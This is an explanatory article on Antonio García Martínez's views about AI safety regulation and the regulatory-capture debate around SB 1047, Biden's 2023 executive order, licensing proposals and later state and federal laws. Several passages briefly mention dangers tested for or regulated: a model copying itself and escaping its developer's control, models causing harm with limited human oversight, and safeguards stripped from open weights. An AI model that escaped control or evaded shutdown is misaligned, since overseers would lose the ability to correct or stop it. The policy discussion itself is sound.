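# Antonio García Martínez on AI safety regulation

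## García Martínez and the AI rules in dispute

Antonio García Martínez is a technology entrepreneur who wrote *Chaos Monkeys* (2016), a memoir of Silicon Valley. People associate him with the view that AI safety rules entrench large companies already in the market and slow American innovation. The dispute centres on three measures from 2023 and 2024: a California bill, SB 1047; an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023; and proposals to license the developers of the most capable AI models. None of the three is in force, but the dispute continues over the newer state laws and federal proposals that have taken their place.

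García Martínez studied physics at Berkeley and in 2005 joined the bank Goldman Sachs, where he worked on pricing as a quantitative analyst. He left in March 2008, during the financial crisis, for the advertising technology company Adchemy. Two years later he co-founded AdGrok and became its chief executive. AdGrok sold software that automated businesses' bidding for advertisements on Google and went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Twitter bought the company in 2011, but García Martínez went to Facebook, where he worked on the early advertising products until April 2013. *Chaos Monkeys* covers those years.

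In 2023 he founded Spindl, an advertising start-up for blockchain applications. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later acquired it, and in February 2025 he became director of advertising at Base, Coinbase's network built on the Ethereum blockchain. He also writes essays and co-hosts the podcast *Moment of Zen*. He has run small companies that depended on a very large company's platform and has worked inside a very large company, which gives him a reasonable basis for an argument about incumbents (companies already established in a market). He has not worked at a developer of large AI models, and he has no known statement specifically on SB 1047, the 2023 executive order or licensing.

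### Regulatory capture

The argument rests on the economic idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gains enough influence over its rules or its regulator to turn them to its own advantage. George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Compliance costs are part of the reason, because they can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule costs $2 million a year to comply with, a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $4 million spends half. The larger company may therefore welcome the rule despite its cost.

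Unequal costs alone don't amount to regulatory capture, though. Fire codes also burden a single restaurant more than a chain, but that doesn't mean the chains wrote them. A critic alleging capture has to show that incumbents shaped the rule, or at least that it favours them. An industry can also use its influence to block or weaken a rule.

The effect of an AI rule depends heavily on its threshold, meaning the training cost, amount of computation or company revenue above which the rule applies. If the threshold is high enough, the start-up in the example pays nothing.

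### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Days before the final votes, Fortune (2024) described it as the first U.S. bill to require companies that build large-scale models to test them for safety. The bill changed considerably between spring and late summer, so some objections to the early version do not apply to the last one.

The March version appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the bill's first hearings. That version applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no minimum training cost. Because training methods get more efficient every year, a small laboratory could eventually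 have matched that performance on a modest budget and been covered by the bill. Before training, developers had to decide whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities and certify the answer, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division. Another clause, aimed at market power, required developers selling access to a covered model to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully among customers.

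The final version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), omitted both the benchmark test and the pricing clause. It defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the computation thresholds. The dollar thresholds were set by statute and adjusted only for inflation, so no regulator could have lowered them to cover cheaper models.

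Before training began, developers above the threshold had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how they would test for dangerous capabilities and under what conditions they would order a shutdown. They had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. The shutdown duty covered only models and copies under the developer's own control, so a company that had released an open model for download did not have to be able to switch off everyone else's copies.

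Before releasing a model, developers would also have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, they would have to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

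The legislature set the bar for critical harm high. It counted:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
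- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek injunctions and damages.

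Two provisions bear directly on capture. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. Nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could sit on it, which is a fairly ordinary guard against capture. But every developer had to consider industry best practices, and a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of developers of similar models. A newcomer would therefore have been judged against standards largely set by incumbents, though this would have affected only newcomers with more than $100 million to spend on one training run.

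Several of the final terms date from August 2024, when Wiener accepted amendments in the Assembly that all made the bill less strict on developers. The amendments dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and moved the division's remaining work to an existing agency. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of "reasonable care", added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and narrowed the Attorney General's power to act before harm occurred.

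The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) noted in June. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by a narrower margin of 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

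Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face strict standards while a small one making critical decisions would face none. He warned that the bill could harm innovation, and he accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But his main objection is hard to reconcile with the capture argument, which holds that safety rules burden small companies, because he wanted the rules to take small models into account.

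### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was long, but only a short part of it placed duties on private companies. That part used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to disclose their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

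This part did not require a company to pass a test or wait for an answer before release. The order created no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have had to come through the 1950 act, under which wilful refusal to supply information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. For a company training models at that scale, the fine is negligible, and writing the reports costs very little compared with training.

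The rest of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidelines for testing models, and other departments were to study risks from biological weapons, set rules for the government's own use of AI, and make it easier for skilled foreigners to come and work in the field. Agencies were also to promote competition in AI and watch for a few firms gaining control of chips, computing power or data. That instruction addressed the worry about incumbents and counts against the view that the order favored large laboratories, though it bound no company.

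President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

### Licensing

The licensing idea reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would also set safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping its developer's control, and independent experts would audit whether models met those standards. He said the rules should not slow down smaller start-ups and open-source projects. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published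 a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither plan, so the threshold for needing a licence and any penalties beyond losing it were never settled.

Unlike a reporting rule, which lets a company file its papers and carry on, a licensing rule makes it wait for the government to act, and it must keep paying its engineers and renting its computers in the meantime. An incumbent with products already on sale can survive a delay that would put a young company out of business. The licensing agency also has discretion over each applicant, which lobbyists can try to influence. The capture argument is therefore strongest against licensing. The proposal came from Altman, the head of a leading laboratory, which is suggestive but does not settle his motive. The promised exemption for smaller developers would have removed much of the harm if Congress had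 written it well.

SB 1047 fell somewhere between the two. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, but they had to conclude that it posed no unreasonable risk, and a court could later find that they were wrong.

### The law as it stands

Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, also a Wiener bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Developers above both must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers above the computation threshold need only publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. The law does not require developers to build in a shutdown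 or undergo audits. A start-up that never trains a model on that scale has no duties under these provisions.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The version she agreed on with legislators is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

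On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. The aim is preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state law on the same subject. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order left SB 53 and RAISE in place and left it to the courts and Congress to override them.

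In June 2026, the federal government issued another order on AI, and two House members tried to settle the question by statute. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could neither pass nor enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bar on state laws would probably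 cover SB 53 and RAISE, whose heaviest duties fall on the biggest developers, so those companies would gain most from it.

Part of the draft has since become a bill. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to the June draft. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to the sponsors' summary, uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

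## What García Martínez has said about AI safety and regulation

García Martínez set out his view of technology regulation most fully in a 2017 article about Google. Most of his known comments on AI date from early 2023 and concern whether it is dangerous, not what the law should require of companies building it.

### The fine on Google

On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The previous record for an EU antitrust fine on a single company was Intel's €1.06 billion in 2009, according to Fortune's *Google Hit With Record $2.7 Billion Fine in EU Antitrust Case* (2017).

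Five days later García Martínez attacked the decision in a Guardian article, *By fining Google, Brussels bureaucrats show themselves to be absurd* (2017). "Those who cannot innovate, regulate," he wrote, and he argued that European attempts to restrain Google had already backfired twice. In 2014 the German publisher Axel Springer insisted that Google News stop showing snippets of its articles. Google complied, and Axel Springer backed down after its inbound traffic fell by 80 percent, by its own account. A lobby group then urged Spain to pass what he called a link tax, which required Google to pay for sending readers to Spanish publishers. Spain passed it, Google pulled out, the publishers lost readers, and the same lobby group wanted Google back.

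The Spanish story is the closest he came to describing regulatory capture, since an established industry obtained a law for its own benefit. But the incumbents were publishers, and the law hurt them. He also overstated Google's exit. The company closed Google News in Spain, not its search engine, and reopened the service in 2022 after Spain changed the law.

He had little sympathy for the chief complainant, Foundem, a price-comparison site started by a husband and wife from Berkshire. In his telling, the case was a fight between two middlemen. Google had invested billions in search technology, while Foundem took product listings from other sites and sent shoppers on to other merchants. He objected that the Commission was treating Google like a public utility, even though the company had spent years defending its position against Microsoft's Bing and smaller rivals. None of this really answers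 the charge, because Google could have used its dominance in search to push its own shopping results even if Foundem's service was worthless. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024.

His argument about competence carries over more easily to AI. The Commission had offered €10 million for a contractor to help it examine Google's search algorithms, and he thought it absurd that officials who had mostly "never run so much as a blog" would oversee the algorithms. He compared this with his time at Facebook, which updated its code every day and by 2017 reportedly did so three times a day. A regulator reviewing such software would probably still be examining a version the company had already replaced. Still, a regulator can hire outside experts, as the Commission sought to do with the €10 million.

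García Martínez predicted that Google would never willingly accept such oversight, which he called "an insufferable brake on innovation". He expected it to pay whatever fines it had to and to leave the EU if pushed hard enough. Google has stayed in the EU. His prediction contains part of the capture argument, because a company of Google's size can treat a fine as a cost of doing business and a start-up can't, but he didn't go on to make that argument.

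He ended by asking why a market of more than 500 million people had produced almost no consumer internet companies of global reach, apart from a few hits such as Spotify and SoundCloud. He implied that the habit of regulating was partly to blame, but he offered no evidence. Other possible causes include Europe's many languages and its smaller supply of venture capital. The Guardian (2017) also ran an opposing piece that called the fine "shocking and welcome". It argued that individual European countries were too small to bring the giant technology companies under the law, but that the EU was big enough.

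The article fits poorly with his reputation as a critic of rules that entrench large companies. In 2017 the regulator sided with a very small company against a very large one, and García Martínez defended the large one. The two positions are compatible if he dislikes regulators regardless of who benefits from their decisions, and the article reads that way.

He also discussed regulation on *World of DaaS*, a podcast from the data company SafeGraph, in an episode called "A New Approach to Regulation". SafeGraph listed the unintended consequences of regulation and the evolution of advertising technology among the subjects. A common argument in the advertising technology industry is that privacy rules favour the largest companies. If the law limits the sharing of personal data between companies, Google and Facebook can still use the data they collect themselves, while small advertising firms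 lose their supply. He knows that market well and may have made this argument, but SafeGraph's summary doesn't include his reasoning.

### *Moment of Zen*

García Martínez started *Moment of Zen* in December 2022 with Dan Romero, who runs the social network Farcaster, and the investor Erik Torenberg. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of "Moment of Zen"* collects the show's published notes up to March 2025. For most episodes, these are a short summary and a list of timestamped headings. A heading shows that a subject came up, and occasionally who raised it, but it is much weaker evidence than a transcript. The producers also liked to joke, so the wording may be theirs and not García Martínez's.

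The first episode, on December 27, featured the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and included about six minutes on the role of government regulation. The notes don't attribute any view in that part to García Martínez.

The plainest record of García Martínez's opinion on AI risk comes from January 8, 2023, when the guest was Amjad Masad, founder of the coding company Replit. The group discussed whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most tasks) would lead to the death of humans. The next heading is "AGM thinks AGI dystopia is bullshit, religion for nerds" (AGM is García Martínez). Three minutes later, they moved on to why people need theories about the end of the world.

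The comparison with religion is an explanation of why people believe in AI catastrophe. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. It is a stronger objection to anyone who would accept no evidence against the belief, and predictions of the end of the world do have a poor record. But researchers can test whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the comparison with religion doesn't help much in judging that.

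García Martínez doesn't use "religion" simply as an insult. SafeGraph listed his pursuit of religion among the subjects of its interview with him, and on *Moment of Zen* he recommended converting to Judaism. In March 2024 the show reran a 2019 interview in which he and the investor Parker Thompson discussed secular religions and the search for community, so he was interested in the idea well before the argument over AI safety became prominent. His complaint may be partly that fear of AI is a poor substitute for actual religion.

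On January 29, 2023, Masad returned with Flo Crivello, the founder of the AI start-up Lindy, and the podcaster Nathan Labenz. Someone predicted that AI would automate all knowledge work within 20 years. The heading "Antonio's AI skepticism" appears less than a minute later, which suggests that García Martínez doubted the forecast. The group later spent about eight minutes on whether incumbents or start-ups would capture the value from AI. The capture argument depends partly on that question, but García Martínez's answer isn't in the notes. Afterwards, he and Crivello had what the producers called a heated debate, but it followed Crivello's criticism of cryptocurrency and was probably about that.

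On February 26, García Martínez and his co-hosts talked with Masad about problems with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Parts of the movement fund work on AI risk. They also discussed "AI doomerism", a dismissive name for the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Under one heading, García Martínez "calls out" Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. The next heading starts 30 seconds later and covers more than nine minutes of criticism of effective altruism and utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. He presumably joined in, but the producers didn't name any of the critics.

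The April 7 episode, with the journalist Mike Solana, opens with two minutes that the producers titled "Antonio's EA rant" and later includes a debate of about ten minutes on AI safety. Two weeks earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. García Martínez had missed the previous week's episode on the letter.

The notes also don't list García Martínez as taking part in the discussion that came closest to the capture argument. On May 26, ten days after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, Solana returned to discuss the hearings with Torenberg and Romero. One heading from that episode is "AI doomerism is just marketing for big AI". García Martínez had been mocking doomerism on the same show for months, but the notes give no basis for attributing this line to him.

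He returned on June 10 for an episode with the technology researcher Nadia Asparouhova that included two minutes on techno-optimism, AI and regulation. On July 23 García Martínez was among the hosts when Andreessen made a case for AI, which the notes credit to Andreessen alone.

The hosts recorded the November 19 episode two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, before anyone knew he would return. They discussed Microsoft's role, OpenAI's unusual legal structure, and access to capital and computing power. They also touched on the "battle" between effective altruism and effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress and opposes most limits on AI. In the episode notes, the heading for that topic comes eight seconds before the next one. García Martínez took part, but the notes don't show whether he thought the board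 was right.

### The three measures

None of the notes for episodes with García Martínez mention SB 1047, the 2023 executive order or licensing. He may have discussed them in a recording, on X or in his newsletter, *The Pull Request*, and a direct quotation from any of those would be better evidence than all the headings.

The timing makes his silence less surprising. When Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023, García Martínez had just been reporting from Israel, and his next episode, a week later, was about the war with Hamas. While the California legislature and then Newsom considered SB 1047, from February to September 2024, he is listed in the notes for five episodes, one of them the 2019 rerun. The new ones were mostly about cryptocurrency, films, and the antitrust case against Apple.

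The episode closest in time was on August 17, 2024. Wiener had amended the bill two days earlier, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the Assembly voted on it 11 days later. García Martínez and his co-hosts interviewed Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, and the regulation they discussed was of cryptocurrency. This is the last episode in the list that names García Martínez.

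Three weeks later, on September 7, the show aired an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that included nearly five minutes on SB 1047. Torenberg and the economist Noah Smith conducted the interview, which first appeared on another podcast, *Econ 102*. It is not evidence of what García Martínez thought of the bill.

### What his objection rests on

García Martínez has expressed doubt that AI is dangerous, distrust of regulators, and impatience with the delays that rules cause. Each could be a reason to oppose AI safety rules, but only the first was about AI. The other two come from an article about a search engine, written more than five years before ChatGPT.

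Doubt about the danger is therefore the best-supported basis for his opposition to AI safety rules. That doubt would lead him to oppose them even if no company had shaped them in its own favor, because a well-written rule against an imaginary danger still wastes money. If he is wrong about the danger, much of his case could fail, but the argument about regulatory capture could survive, since a person can believe that AI is very dangerous and still worry that large laboratories will write the rules to suit themselves.

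His doubts about automation and about catastrophe partly support each other. If AI still can't do most office work in 20 years, it is unlikely to take over the world. But a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid long before it could do every office job, and SB 1047 covered those harms as well as harm from models acting on their own. His known remarks are about the dystopia, but to reject the bill because there was no danger, he would also have to doubt these nearer risks.

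They are also old. He made the January 2023 comments within two months of ChatGPT's release and before GPT-4 came out. Models have become far more capable since then, and he may have changed his mind about AI, as many people have.

García Martínez would probably oppose a new AI agency because he distrusts regulators, and the 2017 article gives a fair idea of how he would argue. This is a guess, and it applies much better to licensing than to a rule that only requires companies to file reports, because officials who had to approve each model would need to understand it in roughly the way he thought Brussels could never understand Google's algorithms.

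### Whether he is an accelerationist

"Accelerationist" is a poor label for García Martínez on this evidence. It is an understandable one, because he ridicules fear of AI, attacks effective altruism and has complained about rules that slow innovation. By late 2023, many people in technology were also describing the argument over AI as effective altruists against accelerationists, so any critic of effective altruism looked like an accelerationist.

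García Martínez took no part in the show's main discussions of the e/acc movement. Romero, Torenberg and Labenz debated two of its pseudonymous founders on March 11, 2023, and Torenberg devoted another episode to it on January 29, 2024. E/acc also came up in the episode of October 7, 2023, about 40 minutes before García Martínez joined the conversation.

Accelerationists generally expect AI to transform the world and want that to happen sooner. García Martínez seems to have doubted that it would do nearly as much as its enthusiasts expected, which would give him less reason to hurry.

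His enthusiasm for Silicon Valley has limits. In an episode on January 14, 2023, the hosts compared Europe with the United States. One of the episode's headings is "Europe is behind, but Antonio prefers it", and the next likens him to a teetotaller who runs a bar.

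## Do AI safety rules protect large labs and slow American innovation?

Other critics have argued against AI safety rules in far more detail than García Martínez. They include Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who made his case in the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. These critics and the rules' supporters disagree about which companies would bear the cost and how much the industry would slow down. Both disputes depend partly on how dangerous AI is.

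### Compliance costs and small firms

Much of the cost of a safety rule doesn't depend on the size of the company. A developer has to write the safety plan, run the tests and answer the regulator whether its model cost $100 million or $1 billion to train. If this work costs $2 million per model, that is 2 percent of the smaller training budget but only 0.2 percent of the larger one. But a start-up with $5 million to spend on training is below SB 1047's threshold and pays nothing.

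So under the final bill, the disadvantage would have fallen on developers just large enough to be covered. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* that very few start-ups have nine-figure computing budgets, and that those that do can probably afford to write and follow a safety plan. He accepted that any compliance burden hurts a small firm more than a large one, but pointed out that the same is true of every law.

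Ball was more worried about the future. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he attacked the early text of SB 1047, which also covered cheaper models that matched the most expensive ones on benchmarks. He argued that as computing became more available, start-ups would reach that level and the bill would cover them. He objected to grouping Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old with probably fewer than 50 employees, with Meta, which had more than 60,000. Ball was right about the early text, but the $100 million minimum in the final bill largely resolves this objection.

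The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relied on that minimum in *In Support of SB 1047* to argue that the bill left small start-ups free to innovate. One of his readers, Seth Finkelstein, replied that a large company could still use the bill to make a smaller rival spend heavily on lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that it wasn't covered. This is less of a threat than it sounds, because the bill did not let private parties sue. The large company could only have asked the Attorney General to act.

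Licensing could cost a small company much more than the compliance work in the example. If a young lab spends $20 million a month on staff and computers, a one-month wait for a licence costs it ten times as much as that work.

### Start-ups that build on open models

Many AI start-ups adapt an existing large model, often an open one that anyone can download, rather than train their own. Under SB 1047 these companies would have had a developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The bill could still have hurt them by making large developers reluctant to release open models.

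Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned during the debate that the bill would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants", according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Li also argued few people would build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down. But the shutdown requirement in the final bill did not cover downloaded copies.

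Another of Aaronson's readers, Nick Moran, made a better objection. Under the bill, the developer of an open model stayed responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million or combined with other software, however much that cost. Moran didn't see how any developer could test for all of that, and thought the bill in effect outlawed releasing the weights of a covered model. Aaronson answered that people can easily remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights. If the model without those safeguards could help someone start a pandemic, he wrote, preventing its release is "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect".

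The two agree that SB 1047 could have kept some open models off the market, but they disagree about how many. The bill required reasonable care, not proof of safety, so a court would probably have accepted the release of a model that gave little help to someone making a weapon. A cautious legal department might have blocked the release anyway, and start-ups would then have been unable to use the model. This seems to be the most serious harm the bill could have done to small companies, and the $100 million threshold would not have prevented it.

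Labs that sell access to closed models would have gained. Patience (2026) argued in *Edition 15* that open models limit what those labs can charge, even without winning much of the market.

### What the companies wanted

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman's call for licensing made it easy to believe that large labs wanted regulation to keep competitors out. Kohler reported that Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support.

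In its letter, OpenAI warned that companies would leave California and argued that Congress should regulate AI. Wiener called the warning a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. Anthropic had objected to an earlier version that let the Attorney General sue for negligence before any disaster happened. After the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement.

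The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported SB 1047, concluded that opposition from three of the biggest AI companies had proved the capture charge "exactly wrong". Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't design the bill to shut out rivals. But a company may oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule hurts its competitors more. OpenAI, which preferred federal regulation, may also still have wanted a licensing agency in Washington. A licence would have given it official permission to operate, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits.

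The suspicion that safety rules protect large labs came back in 2026. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned in September that the rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and would presumably profit from one, which makes his warning more credible. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that the American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models were eroding their commercial advantage. On December 2, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted two Axios journalists who described Anthropic and OpenAI as "begging" for limits, then suggested that the companies might just want to block new competitors.

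A lab's leaders can fear their own models and also expect to profit from a rule about them, so the details of the rule matter more than the sincerity of the people asking for it.

### Research on capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company can capture policy by weakening or preventing a rule. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

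Most of those interviewed feared that the industry would win weak rules or none. Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One of those experts said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. But a former congressional staffer described something close to the classic argument, in which large companies write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

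Most of the experts did not think U.S. AI policy had been captured. But the sample was small, and the interviews took place before SB 1047 had advanced far, so they reflect informed opinion at an early stage.

The history of SB 53 fits the experts' main fear. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied against parts of the bill and that the final law lost safety and liability provisions. Whether this was capture depends on whether those provisions would have served the public, which the two sides dispute.

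In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, sponsorship of research and disregard for existing laws. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits. The most common justification for capture, found in 16 of the articles, was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

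That result doesn't show the claim is false, since a company can make it for selfish reasons and still be right. The count also depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues said they were not measuring how much capture occurs.

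Their list of mechanisms includes the revolving door between government and industry. Ball helped design the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He made his case against SB 1047 more than two years before that, so the job is a poor reason to dismiss it.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argued that other groups besides the AI industry have a reason to try to capture a central AI regulator. AI threatens the interests of lawyers, the healthcare industry, schools and media companies, and any of them might want a regulator to restrict it. This danger is real for an agency that can refuse a licence, but much smaller under SB 53, which gives no official the power to stop a release.

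### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Advertising technology, García Martínez's own industry, provides better evidence on market concentration than AI does. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on vendors, the outside companies that websites use for services such as selling advertising and measuring audiences. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

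| Change from before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | down 15% | back to earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17% | back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | down 24% | down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25.3% | up 6.3% |

Websites were more likely to keep the top vendors, and Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. A rule can therefore help the largest companies even if they never asked for it. The rebound is harder to explain, so Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the short-term figures. Websites may have decided they could safely bring vendors back because regulators imposed few fines that year, and vendor use had already been growing for years.

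The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones. But in Europe the websites, as customers, dropped the smaller vendors. Similarly, even if a threshold exempted a start-up from having to write a safety framework, a hospital choosing an AI supplier might still prefer a large lab that had published one.

### Liability, delay and China

Thierer called the 2023 executive order "back door computing regulation" in comments published in R Street Institute's *Not Much 'Intelligence' in Biden's AI Executive Order, Experts Say*. He predicted that it would bring bureaucratic micromanagement just as the United States began a technological race with China and other countries. The order required reports from the largest developers but no particular safety measures, so his fear makes most sense if it was about later rules. Trump revoked the order before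 that fear could be tested. Ball supported reporting requirements for frontier models and regarded the order as an imperfect attempt at them.

Ball objected much more strongly to liability. Courts settle the meaning of a vague law through litigation, and he argued that the time and expense can bankrupt a young company before it has tried its idea. He also expected officials to stretch the law and apply it unevenly. He cited the experience of anyone who has tried to build a nuclear power plant in the United States as evidence that officials do enforce burdensome laws as written.

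Supporters replied that SB 1047 was unusually mild. Companies would have chosen their own safeguards, and Salib added that the bill capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". Aaronson argued that anyone who thinks AI can't cause serious harm should not object to liability that matters only if harm occurs.

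A reader called Neil found a gap in Aaronson's argument. Companies would have had to write their safety plans before any accident, and a court could compare the plans, so the safest legal course would be to copy everyone else. Every company would then share any flaw in the common plan.

Critics argue that rules hold back American labs while Chinese labs catch up. Compliance costs of 2 percent or less are unlikely to determine who leads, but a long delay or a ban on releasing open models might. Wiener's point that the bill covered anyone serving Californians does little to address this concern, because Americans can download a Chinese open model whose developer has no business in California. If American companies stopped releasing open models, some start-ups would switch to Chinese ones, which would not make anyone safer.

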